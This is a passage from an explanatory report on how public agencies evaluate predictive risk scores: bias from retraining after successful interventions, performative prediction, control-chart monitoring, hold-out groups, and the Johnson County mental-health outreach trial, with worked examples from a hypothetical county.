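When a model's scores no longer match outcomes as well as they did, an agency will usually retrain it on newer data. That is sensible if the world has changed, but harmful if the outcomes changed because the agency's help worked. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2020) compares the problem to influenza vaccination. A high estimated risk leads to mass vaccination, so few people fall ill. A model trained on that season's data would estimate a low risk, and the vaccine might then seem unnecessary.

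The invented county can make the same error. Suppose it has two groups of 100 people, with an untreated risk of 50% in Group A and 40% in Group B. The team again has a list of 100 people, reaches 60 of them, and cuts the risk of those 60 by 40%. This lowers the listed group's booking rate by 24%.

| Round | Group on the list | Bookings in A | Bookings in B | Group the retrained model ranks first |
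|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Neither | 50 | 40 | A |
| 1 | A | 38 | 40 | B |
| 2 | B | 50 | 30 | A |
| 3 | A | 38 | 40 | B |

In round 1 the visits reduce Group A's booking rate to 38%. The retrained model uses 38% as the group's risk and ranks it below Group B, so the team goes elsewhere. Without the visits, Group A goes back to 50 bookings. The next retraining puts it back on the list, and the cycle starts again. In the rounds when Group A gets no visits, it has 12 more bookings, but the county total rises only from 78 to about 80, which few managers would notice.

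The scores can settle down if the county's response is gentler. Suppose instead that the county matches the amount of help to the score, so that a score of 50% brings enough help to cut a person's risk by 40%, and a score of 30% brings enough to cut it by 24%. For someone with an untreated risk of 50%, successive models will give scores of 50%, 30%, 38%, 35% and 36%, and then stay near 36%. The score then correctly predicts what will happen after the county acts on it, but a caseworker who reads it as the person's risk without help will underestimate that risk by 14 percentage points.

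Liley and colleagues prove a general version of both patterns for cases in which a higher score always brings more help. The scores either settle at a single value or swing between two, depending on how strongly the help responds to the score and how strongly risk responds to the help. Neither result generally leads to the fewest bad outcomes for the money. They also show that a better method of fitting the model can have worse observed accuracy, so an agency might reject an improvement because its old model distorted the data. Their analysis assumes that each round involves new people or that the help has worn off. The trap can also arise with lasting help, but the numbers would change differently from round to round.

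In *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems*, Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2024) define performative bias as the difference between the risk with the model in use and the risk without it. In their simulation, bad outcomes fell sharply when an agency started acting on a model and rose again after the agency retrained the model on the results.

Scotland faced this problem when it replaced its score. The third version of SPARRA came into use in 2012 and 2013, and researchers trained the fourth on records from 2013 to 2018, when doctors could already see the third version's scores. If doctors had been protecting patients with some risk factor, the new model might treat that factor as harmless. The researchers proposed giving doctors the higher of the old and new scores, although this made accuracy and calibration slightly worse. This would work well in the invented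 county, because Group A would keep its original 50% and stay at the top of the list. But if Group A's untreated risk really fell to 38%, perhaps because judges stopped issuing warrants for missed court dates, the old score would keep the group at the top without good reason.

The right remedy depends on why the outcomes changed. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) distinguishes drift with outside causes, such as an ageing population, from drift caused by the use of the model itself. Retraining corrects for the first kind but builds the second into the next model. The two can look the same in the outcome data, as the 38% example shows. An agency can handle this problem better if it records whom it helped and when, or if it keeps a hold-out group and trains the next model on that group.

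### The theory of performative prediction

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, put these effects into a general theory. Ordinary machine learning assumes a fixed source of data, D, and looks for the model with the smallest average error on it. Write θ for the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions. The theory replaces D with D(θ), the data that result when people act on the model with parameters θ. The model's average error on those data is its performative risk:

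PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ)

Here Z is one person's records and outcome, and ℓ measures the error of the prediction. Changing θ changes both the predictions and the outcomes used to test them.

A model is performatively stable if it has the smallest error on the data that its own use produces, so retraining on that data gives the same model back. It is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. An example adapted from the same work, in which a coin's chance of landing heads depends on the forecast, shows that the two can differ. The chance is 70% without a forecast, and a forecast above 50% raises it by a fifth of the amount over 50%. A forecast of 70% therefore raises the chance to 74%. Retraining moves the forecast to 74%, which raises the chance to 74.8%. With further retraining, the forecast settles at 75%, where it is stable and perfectly calibrated.

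If ℓ is the squared error, the optimal forecast is about 83%. The coin then lands heads about 77% of the time, so the forecast is too high. But its average error is smaller than an accurate forecast's (0.183 against 0.188), because it makes the coin more predictable. If heads stood for a jail booking, the model with the smallest error would be one that sent more people to jail.

The main reason for an agency to be careful with the theory is that performative risk measures prediction error, not how people fare. Boeken and colleagues object that a warning is supposed to prompt action that prevents the predicted outcome, so matching the final outcome is a poor goal for a model that gives warnings. They propose that such a model estimate the risk people would face if nobody used it.

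The theory is more useful for judging whether repeated retraining will settle on a stable model. Perdomo and colleagues prove that it will if the error measure is well behaved and a small change in the model causes a small enough change in the data. If those conditions fail, retraining may never settle. The county's fixed list of 100 can easily violate the second condition. In the table above, a difference of two percentage points between the groups' scores moved every visit from one group to the other.

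### When the problem is small

The observed rate differs from untreated risk by the proportion h × e. This gap is small if the agency helps few people or the help does little, and the agency can then use the observed rate as a rough estimate of untreated risk.

In the Los Angeles pilot that Blackwell and colleagues studied, about a fifth of the people on the list enrolled, and their adjusted rate of recorded homelessness was 4.3 percentage points lower than that of the people who did not enroll. Even if the programme caused the whole difference, it would have lowered the rate for the full list by only about 0.9 points, so the outcomes would still be a reasonable test of the model.

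However, a small average effect can hide a large effect on some people. If the few people an agency helps all live in the same housing project, a retrained model may associate living there with low risk. The Scottish researchers disregarded the influence of SPARRA's earliest versions because those versions had covered less than 30% of the population. That low coverage is reassuring only if the scores prompted little effective care among the people covered.

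Outcomes also remain a fair test of the predictions when the help people receive has little effect. Wisconsin has a system that warns schools which pupils may drop out. Liu and colleagues cite an observational study which suggested that the system had weak or no effects on pupils' success. If so, the pupils' later results can still be used to test its predictions.

The problem does not arise if the agency cannot change the outcome, as when a forecaster predicts rain, or does not try to. Public Health Scotland can add up SPARRA scores to estimate how many emergency admissions hospitals should expect next year, and planning for those admissions need not prevent any. But if doctors use the same scores to choose patients for extra care, that care will affect later admissions, and the planners will have to allow for the effect.

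## How is performance monitored as outcomes arrive?

Once the invented county's January list has matured, results for another 100 people arrive every month. Some lists will have more bookings than the scores predicted, and others fewer. The county should decide before the results come in how it will tell ordinary variation from a real change, because almost any run of numbers can look meaningful afterwards.

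Factories have long used control charts for this purpose. A control chart tracks a running statistic that measures how far recent results have moved from what the county expected. The control limit is the largest movement the county will attribute to chance. When the statistic crosses the limit, the chart gives an alarm and somebody has to look for the cause.

### A worked chart

The cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up deviations that would look harmless one at a time. Suppose the scores predict 50 bookings on every list, and the county is still in shadow mode, so no visits affect the outcomes. For each matured list, the county subtracts the actual bookings from the predicted bookings, takes off an allowance of 2.5, and adds the result to a running total that can never fall below zero:

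C(t) = max(0, C(t − 1) + predicted − actual − 2.5)

The smallest change the county wants to catch is a fall of five bookings per list, and the allowance is half of that, or 2.5. The control limit is 20.

| List | Actual bookings | Predicted − actual − 2.5 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 52 | −4.5 | 0 |
| February | 47 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| March | 44 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| April | 49 | −1.5 | 2.5 |
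| May | 43 | 4.5 | 7.0 |
| June | 42 | 5.5 | 12.5 |
| July | 45 | 2.5 | 15.0 |
| August | 41 | 6.5 | 21.5 (alarm) |

The alarm comes from seven low counts in a row. No single count is unusual by itself, since about 96% of lists would have between 40 and 60 bookings if the true rate were 50%. A second chart with the signs reversed would detect too many bookings.

A lower limit detects a real fall sooner but causes more false alarms. With a limit of 20, chance alone would cause an alarm about once every 28 years on average, and a real fall of five bookings per list would take about eight lists to detect. A limit of 10 would detect the same fall in about four lists but cause a false alarm roughly every three years.

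### Repeated testing

Running an ordinary significance test on each list as it matures, instead of using the chart, would produce too many false alarms. A test at the 5% level gives a false alarm 5% of the time when nothing has changed. With a new test every month, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^n after n months, which is 46% after a year and 71% after two. If the county tests five groups of residents separately, it runs 60 tests a year, and the chance of at least one false alarm in that year rises to about 95%.

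Testing the pooled results to date each month is better, but ten such tests at the 5% level still have about a 19% chance of producing at least one false alarm.

An agency can limit false alarms by setting the chance of having any during the whole monitoring period and dividing that chance among the tests. A county that accepts a 10% chance of a false alarm over 24 monthly tests can allow each test about 0.4%. Each test then requires stronger evidence to raise an alarm, so real changes take longer to detect.

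### The delay from a long horizon

The chart above needs about eight lists to detect a fall of five bookings, and the outcomes for each list take a year to arrive. If the model develops a fault, the alarm is likely to come about 20 months later, after the county has used faulty scores to choose some 2,000 people. The delay would be about nine months with a 30-day horizon and 26 months with the 18-month horizon used in Los Angeles.

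The chart detects an outside change somewhat sooner. If judges stop issuing warrants for missed court dates, bookings fall immediately for everyone, including people on lists drawn earlier in the year. But the next list to complete its follow-up has only one month under the new practice, so its count barely changes. The full effect appears only in lists drawn after the change. If bookings are spread evenly over the year, the chart would give an alarm after about 16 months.

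### The hospital readmission study

So far nobody has acted on the scores. Once the outreach team does, success can look like failure on a chart of this kind. In the earlier example where visits cut the bookings on each list from 50 to 38, the running total would pass 20 on the third matured list. In the example where untreated risk had risen to 66% and visits brought the count back to 50, the chart would not signal the rise in risk.

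*Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest comparison of charts for this situation. Its example is a model that predicts unplanned hospital readmissions within 30 days. The model estimates a patient's risk with and without a five-day follow-up appointment. After seeing the score, a doctor either books the appointment or discharges the patient without one.

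The researchers compared three criteria for a working model. The simplest requires the model's average predictive values to stay above set thresholds. These values are the share of flagged patients who are readmitted, called precision, and the share of unflagged patients who are not. Hospitals already understand these figures, but in an average, an improvement in one group can hide a decline in another. A stricter criterion sets separate thresholds for each subgroup, which requires more data at the start and more tests.

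The strictest criterion is that no subgroup gets overconfident predictions, meaning predictions more extreme than the true risk. A predicted 80% is overconfident if the true risk is 70%, and so is a predicted 20% if the true risk is 30%. In symbols,

s × (predicted risk − true risk) ≤ δ

where s is 1 for predictions above 50% and −1 for those below, and δ is a small tolerance. An alarm on this chart is harder to interpret. It may come from a very small group, or from a model that was poorly calibrated from the beginning.

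The researchers tried each criterion on observational and randomised data. In the observational data, doctors freely chose who got an appointment and followed the model closely. In the randomised data, appointments were assigned at random, with probabilities that favoured the model's recommendation less strongly. A patient whose predicted risk would fall by 50 percentage points with an appointment had about a 95% chance of getting one in the observational data and about a 73% chance in the randomised data.

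| Criterion | Ease of interpretation | What it needs with observational data | What it needs with randomised data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average predictive values | High | Some chance of either option for every kind of patient; records that explain doctors' choices; a learning period before monitoring | Some chance of either option for every patient |
| Subgroup predictive values | High | The same | The same |
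| No overconfident predictions | Medium | Records that explain doctors' choices | No further assumption |

All the patients were simulated. The researchers trained a model on 5,000 of them and then left it unchanged. They set each chart's limit to allow a 10% chance of a false alarm over 4,000 further patients, spread evenly over 80 batches of 50. In each of 12 scenarios, the true risks suddenly moved by 10 or 20 percentage points after the first 500 of these patients. The change affected either patients with an appointment or those without one. Within that group, it applied to everyone, to those in a subgroup that the charts monitored (40% of patients), or to those in a subgroup that only partly matched the monitored one (35%).

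A seventh chart tracked predictive values without correcting for the doctors' treatment choices. It was the fastest to detect the change when everyone was affected, partly because doctors acting on the model's predictions had already lowered the model's observed precision, but it was among the slowest in other scenarios. Of the charts that did correct for treatment choices, the one for overconfident predictions was consistently the most likely to detect the change, and its lead was generally larger when the change was small or affected fewer patients. Neither of the other two criteria was always better than the other.

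Randomisation sped up detection when the risks changed for patients with appointments, but slowed it down when they changed for patients without appointments, because the observational data contained more of the latter. It made little difference to the chart for overconfident predictions. Feng and colleagues conclude that using this chart with observational data is a reasonable choice for the hospital.

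An agency should be careful about copying that choice. The simulated change pulled high risks down and low risks up, which is the error that the winning chart is designed to detect. The simulated doctors' choices also depended only on the model's estimates, so the records fully explained them. But an outreach worker might skip someone because a neighbour says he has moved away, and no database holds that information. The time scale also differs, because the invented county would need 40 months to list 4,000 people and its outcomes take a year to arrive instead of 30 days.

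### Reweighting by the chance of treatment

The charts for predictive values use reweighting to correct for treatment, as Coston and colleagues did with the Allegheny hotline data. This gives more weight to unvisited people whose records resemble those of people the team usually visits.

To do this, the agency must know the chance of a visit for each kind of person. It can estimate those chances after launch, but only once staff have settled into a pattern, and the estimates go out of date if the pattern changes. Every kind of person must also have a realistic chance of going unvisited. If the team reaches 98% of the people with the highest scores, each person it misses counts as 50, and one booking more or less can change the result substantially.

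The problem gets worse as staff come to trust the model. In *Monitoring machine learning-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of performativity*, Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2024) simulated three levels of trust. At the medium level, a patient with a predicted risk of 80% had a 1-in-5 chance of going untreated. At the highest level, the chance was about 1 in 4,000, and the reweighted chart never detected a real change, even though the researchers had given it the true chances of treatment, which no agency would know.

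### Calibration among untreated people

The same researchers recommend a simpler method that uses only people who did not get the extra help and checks whether those with a given score still have the event as often as before. This requires no estimate of anyone's chance of treatment, but it does require one of two assumptions.

One assumption is that, among people with the same score, the choice of whom to help is unrelated to their untreated risk. An agency can weaken this assumption by also comparing people who are alike in other recorded ways, such as age. The other assumption is that the untreated people always differ from the rest by the same amount. In an earlier example, the 40 people the team could not reach had an untreated risk of 65%, against 50% for the whole list. If that 15-point gap stays the same, a rise from 65% to 75% among the unreached means that risk on the whole list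 has also risen by ten points.

The gap could easily change. Los Angeles added a specialist outreach team in 2023, and a better team will leave unreached only the people who are hardest to find. The booking rate among unreached people could then rise even if nobody's underlying risk changed. In a simulation by Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, a badly timed change in which patients were chosen reduced the chance of detecting a real decline by 30%.

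The method also needs a baseline from a period when the model was working. When the baseline was too small, false alarms exceeded the intended rate. The researchers used a baseline of 200 patients in a test on real hospital data. To match that, the invented county, with 40 unreached people on each list, would need five lists and then a year for the last list's outcomes to arrive. The other 5,900 residents could supply a baseline much faster, but only for lower scores.

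The hospital test used records of 2,434 surgical patients and a model that predicted nausea after an operation. Monitoring began in December 2019, and the calibration chart signaled an alarm in late 2020. When the researchers instead retrained the model continually and monitored it from October 2020, the chart signaled no alarm. But the retrained model's AUC, a measure of how well it ranks patients, rose only from 0.54 to 0.59, and 0.50 is no better than chance. A calibration chart can therefore show no problem with a model that hardly distinguishes one person from another, so an agency that rations help by rank also needs to track precision.

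### The cost of a hold-out group

If the county randomly chooses a hold-out group from each list and does not visit them, it does not have to guess why staff helped one person and not another. It must still assume that its visits to other people do not affect the hold-out group, and that no other service gives the group similar help because of the scores.

The difficulty is the number of people. To estimate a rate p to within a margin m, with 95% confidence, the county needs about

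n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / m²

For a rate of 50% and a margin of five percentage points, n is 384. If the county holds out ten people a month, the results take years:

| Margin | People | Months of enrolment | Months until the last outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±10 points | 96 | 10 | 22 |
| ±7 points | 196 | 20 | 32 |
| ±5 points | 384 | 39 | 51 |
| ±3 points | 1,067 | 107 | 119 |

A chart can signal a change before the estimate is that precise, but detection is still slow when the group is small. With ten people a month and the same false-alarm rate as before, a ten-point change in untreated risk would take about 17 lists to detect, and the outcomes for each list would take a year to arrive.

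The county may also want to train its next model on the hold-out group. In *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, an earlier version of the work on untreated patients, Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022) warn that a team must keep the data for updating a model separate from the data for monitoring it. The county would have to split the ten people it holds out each month between the two uses or hold out more.

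Holding people out also harms some of them. If offering visits lowers the booking rate from 50% to 38%, it would have prevented about 46 bookings among 384 people held out. The team can still approach 100 people a month, so it can offer the freed places to the next people on the list. If their untreated risk is 45% and visits reduce it in the same proportion, the visits prevent about 41 of their bookings. The county therefore has about five more bookings over three years. That is a modest increase in exchange for knowing whether the model still works, but the people held out bear a much larger loss of about 46 bookings.

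### Who may fairly be held out?

A hold-out group is easiest to defend when the agency cannot help everyone and does not know whether its help works. A lottery then moves a place from one person to another with a similar claim. Allegheny County was in that position with rental assistance.

Whether an agency can randomise a service also depends on the stakes. *Towards a Post-Market Monitoring Framework for Machine Learning-based Medical Devices*, a workshop paper by Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023), suggests that hospitals may be willing to randomise anti-nausea drugs because nausea after surgery is not life-threatening. That argument would not justify ignoring a credible report that a child is being beaten. An agency could, however, withhold an optional extra, such as a voluntary parenting programme, while still giving every family the usual response to such reports.

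The county can give people different chances of being held out. For example, it could hold out 5% of the top 50 people on each list and 15% of the other 50. It would still hold out ten people a month on average, but only a quarter of them would come from the top half. Because the county chose the probabilities, it can reweight the results exactly. The estimate would be less precise, however, so a margin of error of five points would take about 512 people instead of 384.

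If the county held out only people near the threshold, it could not tell from their outcomes whether the model still works for people with the highest scores, whom it most wants to find. This approach would seem even fairer, though, because people near the threshold came closest to missing the list.

A hold-out group should also have an end date. The county can justify withholding visits only while it lacks good evidence that they prevent bookings.

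### Assigning predictions at random

An agency may not know whether its predictions affect outcomes. A probation officer who sees a score might supervise someone more closely or might ignore it. In *Actions Have Consequences*, Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026) propose a test for such effects, Outcome Performativity A/B Detection (OP-AB). It is meant for use during data collection, before an agency trains or launches a model.

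The method gives each person a random label of "high risk" or "low risk" instead of the model's prediction, and staff act on it as they would on a real one. Once the outcomes are known, the agency compares those of the two groups with a chi-squared test, a standard test for a difference between proportions. Since the groups were assigned at random, a significant difference means that the predictions changed the outcomes. Comparing people whom a real model had labelled high and low risk would not show this, because those people were different to begin with.

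If a and b are the event rates in the two groups, the estimated number of people needed in each is

N = 3.841 × [2(a + b) − (a + b)²] / [2(a − b)²]

where 3.841 is the value at which the test becomes significant at the 5% level. For booking rates of 50% and 38%, N is about 132. At that size the average result only just reaches significance, so the test would miss the effect about half the time. For an 80% chance of finding it, the county would need about twice as many people, or roughly 270 in each group.

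In simulations, Gower-Winter and Krempl could detect very large effects with ten people per group. When the two groups' rates were almost equal, even 10,000 were not enough. They call such cases "regions of indistinguishability", where an agency cannot detect the effect with the number of people it can test.

The researchers knew of no real dataset built to study the question, so they used one from a Japanese fashion website that had randomly varied where recommended items appeared on the page. They treated an item's position as the prediction and a click as the outcome. Position affected clicks in the men's data (p = 0.014) but not in the women's (p = 0.87). The effect was so small that the test detected it in only 52% of samples of 100,000. In the women's data, the false detection rate stayed below 5%. This shows that the test behaves as expected on real records, but an item's position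 on a web page is very different from a risk score.

For a public agency, the main obstacle is the coin toss, because staff would treat half of the people at high risk as low risk and spend much of their time on people who did not need them. The method also needs accurate outcome records and has to wait for outcomes to mature, a delay the researchers did not study. It assumes that predictions affect everyone in a similar way, so a positive result is more informative than a negative one. If visits kept some residents out of jail but led to the arrest of as many others, the two groups would have the same booking rate and the test would show no effect.

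The hypothetical county can get much the same answer in a less drastic way by comparing its hold-out group with the rest of the list, since these groups also differ only by chance. If it holds out ten people from each list and offers visits to the other 90, it needs about 150 held-out people for an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 50% to 38%. Enrolling that many takes 15 months, and follow-up takes another year.

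### After an alarm

An alarm shows that results have changed, but not why. In the nausea study, Feng, Gossmann and colleagues list several possible causes that the chart could not distinguish. The hospital had changed how it gave anti-nausea drugs, the pandemic had changed which patients had surgery, and the virus had affected many patients' health.

The running total can help date a change. In the worked example, it was last at zero with the January list, so the change probably began to show with the February list. But that list's outcomes span a whole year, so the cause could have occurred at any time in that year. A dated log of changes to software, police practice, court rules and staffing makes the cause much easier to find.

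The county should then look at different groups of people to separate the likely causes:

| Cause | Held-out people | People offered visits | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data fault | Recorded rate may change | Recorded rate may change | Missing bookings, failed record matches, scores that the county cannot reproduce |
| Changed conditions | Rate moves away from the scores | Rate usually moves the same way | Similar changes among residents not on the list; new police or court practice |
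| Changed staff behaviour | Rate stays close to the scores | Rate changes | A change in how many people the team reaches, or in which ones |
| Successful service | Rate stays close to the scores | Rate falls below the scores | The gap opens after visits begin |

The county checks for data faults first because they are the quickest to rule out and can look like any of the other causes. It can repeat the checks it used before any outcomes arrived, but it must now check the outcome records too. If the jail's computer stopped sending bookings for one police district, the scores would seem too high even though nobody's behaviour had changed.

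Next, the county should find out whether the inputs have changed or whether their relation to the outcomes has changed. Fybish and Susnjak call the first a covariate shift and the second a concept shift. In their example of a covariate shift, a hospital triage system changes which patients arrive and when, but not how their symptoms relate to their illnesses. A model can remain accurate through such a shift, so the county's chart compares bookings with the scores rather than with last year's count.

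Changes in staff behaviour are easy to overlook because they may not appear in the model's data. In one simulation by Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, doctors began to follow the model more closely partway through, and a chart of the model's overall error rate gave far too many false alarms. If the county's team starts visiting the people who are easiest to find, the results will change even if the model and the residents have not. The county therefore needs to record whom the team tried to reach, whom it visited, and when.

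The hold-out group provides the best evidence of whether the service is working or conditions have changed. If 50% of the held-out people have a booking, as predicted, and only 38% of the others do, the visits are probably working. If both rates are 38%, risk has fallen for everyone and the visits may be doing nothing. But when the August list matures, the county will have outcomes for only 80 held-out people. Their rate will have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points either way, so the county could barely tell 50% from 38%. For smaller differences, it would have to rely on the team's visit records and what it knows about the police and the courts.

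Several causes can also act at once. A successful service can hide a rise in risk, so the county should regularly compare the held-out people's outcomes with their scores, even when the main chart shows no unusual change.

The right response depends on the cause. If the data are faulty, the county should fix the fault, correct the scores, and reconsider people whom the faulty scores kept off the list. If conditions have changed, it may need to retrain the model, preferably on people whose outcomes its visits did not affect. If the team has changed how it works, the county should talk to the team before changing the model. If the visits are working, it should keep the model as it is and not retrain it on the lowered booking rates. After any correction, the county has to restart the chart with a new baseline, which will take a year to mature. The county should have written a rule before the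 trial began for whether the team may keep using the scores during the investigation.

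## How can a trial show whether using the scores helps?

A hold-out group can show whether visits help the people on the invented county's list, but not whether the model finds better candidates than the county's old method or whether staff make better decisions when they can see a score. Those questions need different comparisons, so the county has to decide what it wants to know before it assigns anyone to a group.

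### Matching the design to the question

| Question | What the agency assigns at random | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| Does the service help people with high scores? | The offer of the service, among people with similar scores | Outcomes with and without the offer |
| Who benefits most? | The offer, within several bands of risk | The effect of the offer in each band |
| Does seeing the score change decisions? | Whether the official sees the score | Decisions with and without it |
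| Does the model choose better than another method? | The offer, among people whom only one of the two methods selects | The effect of the offer on each method's selections |

An agency can test the model as well as the service by randomising the service within bands of risk, usually called tiers. The control group gets no visits, so its outcomes show how often the event happens at each level of the score.

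Randomising access to the score, as the economists Grimon and Mills did in a child-protection trial, shows whether scores change officials' decisions. Testing whether they improve outcomes takes far more cases. Suppose staff who see the score offer a service to 60% of people instead of 50%, and the service cuts a person's risk of a bad outcome by 20 percentage points. The average risk falls by only two points, because only one person in ten gets an extra offer. For an 80% chance of detecting the change in decisions, the agency needs fewer than 400 people in each group. For the same chance of detecting the change in outcomes, it needs about 9,800 in each group if the average risk is about 50%.

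To compare two ways of choosing people, the county only needs to randomise those who are on one list but not the other, because anyone on both lists would get a visit either way. Vajiac and colleagues planned a trial of rental assistance in Allegheny County that would have allowed this comparison, since it would have randomised assistance within both the model's list and the existing one.

### When people and officials come back

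A child-protection hotline can keep its trial groups separate by randomising households instead of individual reports and keeping each household in the same group throughout. If it randomised each report, a family's March report could come with a score and its May report without one. The official who takes the May call might then find the March score in the file, and whatever the agency did in March might have changed the family's situation. Households are a better unit than children here because a visit about one child affects the others living there.

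When an official handles many cases, a score shown in one may affect decisions in others, though the usual analysis assumes it doesn't. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (Raji and Liu, 2025) discusses a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which one judge saw risk scores only for defendants with even case numbers. A judge who wants to be consistent might ignore scores that are available only half the time.

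In the simplest version of their model, a judge follows the scores only if more than a certain share of past cases came with one. If that share is 60%, a trial that shows scores in half of all cases will find no effect, even though the judge would follow every score once the court provided them for everybody.

The error can also go the other way, because officials may pay more attention to scores in a small trial than in routine use. Raji and Liu model officials who respond less as they see more high-risk flags or more failed predictions. These models draw on psychology research, not measurements of how judges behave, but they give a good reason to doubt that half a rollout has half the effect.

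Assigning whole teams to work with or without scores keeps officials from switching back and forth. The cost is statistical, because cases that the same team handles tend to turn out alike. The number of cases needed rises by a factor of about

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of cases per team and ρ is the share of the variation in outcomes that comes from differences between teams. With 50 cases per team and a ρ of 0.05, the factor is 3.45, so 1,000 cases carry about as much information as 290 independent ones.

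School trials have the same limitation. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) describes a US Department of Education trial of systems that warn schools which pupils may drop out. The trial covered about 38,000 pupils but randomised only 73 schools. After a year, chronic absence was slightly lower in the schools with a warning system, but the researchers found no effect on suspensions or low grades.

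An agency with a single team can randomise days instead, showing scores on some days and hiding them on others. This gives the trial many units to randomise and is easy to run, but the same staff still work under both conditions, and a family that calls on Monday and again on Thursday may fall into both groups.

A larger agency can randomise at two levels. It first randomly assigns each office a share of cases that will come with scores, say 25%, 50% or 100%, and then picks those cases at random within the office. If staff in the 100% offices respond to a score differently from staff in the 25% offices, the share of cases with scores affects how staff use them. Economists use this design to study job schemes, where a jobseeker who gets help may take a vacancy that another would have filled. Raji and Liu note that studies of officials working with algorithms have rarely used it.

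### The Johnson County trial

Johnson County's trial tested the service, outreach by the county mental health centre's mobile crisis team, which could approach 100 extra people a month. At any time, about 8,000 residents qualified because they had left jail in the past three years and had some history of mental health or substance use needs. Rodolfa and colleagues randomly assigned each person once to an outreach group or a control group. People who entered the data later were assigned when they first appeared.

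Each month the model scored everyone, and the researchers filled the 100 places from three tiers of the outreach group:

| Tier | Scores | Places a month | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Top fifth | 40 | At random from the 50 people with the highest scores |
| Middle | Middle fifth | 40 | At random from the whole tier |
| Low | Bottom two-fifths | 20 | At random from the whole tier |

They drew up a matching list from the control group by the same rules. A person could stay on the lists for two months and then had to be left off for a year. The crisis team received the names without tiers or ranks, so it could not try harder with the people at highest risk. The team phoned people first and then knocked on their doors.

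People in the control group could still get the county's existing services, for example after a screening in jail, so the trial measured what outreach added to those services. Outreach had room to add something, because only ten of the 100 people whom the model ranked highest in January 2019 had any contact with the mental health centre in the following month.

The researchers estimated the intention-to-treat effect by comparing everyone selected for outreach, whether or not the team reached them, with everyone on the control lists. Comparing only the people who answered the door with the control group would have repeated the problem in the Los Angeles pilot, where people who enrolled differed from those who did not. The researchers also could not identify everyone the outreach had reached, because nobody knew who had listened to a voicemail or read a leaflet. The intention-to-treat effect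 is more useful for budgeting too, since failed attempts take staff time.

Results in the control group confirmed that the model ranks people well. In the high tier, 51% had a new jail booking within a year, far more than in the other two tiers. This figure is not comparable to the 82% in the last historical test, which ranked everyone released from the jail, about 27,000 people, while the trial covered only residents with mental health needs. The trial also counted each person once and took people off its lists for a while after two months, so the lists reached further down the ranking. The pandemic also reduced bookings.

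The effects of outreach in the high tier were as follows:

| Outcome within a year | Control group | Estimated change with outreach | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any service from the mental health centre | 16% | +10.8 points | 0.002 |
| Any admission to one of its programmes | 10% | +4.5 points | 0.10 |
| Any ambulance run | 17% | −2.9 points | 0.37 |
| Any arrest | 24% | −6.0 points | 0.10 |
| Any jail booking | 51% | −3.7 points | 0.41 |
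| Days in jail | 44.1 | −11.8 days | 0.08 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if outreach had no effect. Outreach clearly led more people to use the centre's services, and that result would remain statistically significant after correcting for testing six outcomes in three tiers. The evidence that it kept people out of jail is much weaker. Arrests, bookings and days in jail all fell, but one arrest can affect all three, so they aren't three independent pieces of evidence. The arrest records also came from only two cities, which together have 54% of the county's population.

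Rodolfa and colleagues suggest that bookings may have changed less than arrests because many bookings follow a missed court date in an older case. Chance could also easily produce this difference.

The pandemic overlapped with everyone's follow-up year. The team replaced home visits with letters, and the police and courts sent fewer people to jail. Among people who joined the trial before October 2019, and so had at least six months of follow-up before the pandemic, outreach lowered bookings by an estimated 5.4 points. Among those who joined later, the estimate was 1.7 points. The pandemic may have weakened the programme, but the difference between the two estimates could easily be due to chance. Because the pandemic affected both the outreach and control groups, it did not bias the comparison between them, but it does make the results a poor guide to an ordinary year.

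The paper also gives two different totals for participants, 3,221 in the text and 1,523 when the groups in its table are added up. The table is almost certainly right. The trial enrolled people from May 2019 to January 2020, and nine monthly lists of 100 names for each group could hold at most 1,800 people. The standard error reported for bookings also fits the table's count of 508 people in the high tier, not the 1,009 in the text. The paper is a preprint dated September 2025 and still contains unfinished passages, although the last follow-up year ended in January 2021.

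The researchers left out anyone the crisis team had contacted in the previous two months, which may have made outreach look slightly more effective than it was. They applied this rule to both groups, but the trial itself led the team to contact people in the outreach group, and people with lower scores would then have replaced them. This might explain why 276 different people filled the outreach group's 360 high-tier places, while only 232 filled the control group's. But the two groups had similar numbers of past bookings, and the estimates adjust for them, so any bias is probably small.

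### What the trial could detect

The power of a trial is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size, and researchers usually aim for at least 80%. If an event happens to a share p of people, and the two groups have n₁ and n₂ members, the smallest difference that a trial can detect with 80% power is about

2.8 × √[p × (1 − p) × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for a test at the 5% level, and 0.84, for 80% power. With a booking rate of 51% and groups of 232 and 276, the smallest effect the trial had an 80% chance of detecting is just over 12 percentage points. Outreach would have had to cut the booking rate from 51% to about 39%, which is a lot to expect from a phone call and a visit.

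The trial therefore did not show that outreach fails to prevent bookings. The estimated effect was −3.7 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −12.5 to +5. That interval includes both no effect and a reduction of a quarter in the high tier's bookings.

If the true effect was 3.7 points, the trial had about a 13% chance of finding a significant result. An 80% chance would have required about 2,900 people in each group. The trial added around 28 people a month to each group in the high tier, so it would have had to run for more than eight years.

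A significant result from such a small trial would also have been misleading, because only an estimate of about 8.8 points or more could have reached significance, more than double the assumed true effect. Stopping a trial at the first promising result, without a rule set in advance, exaggerates effects further.

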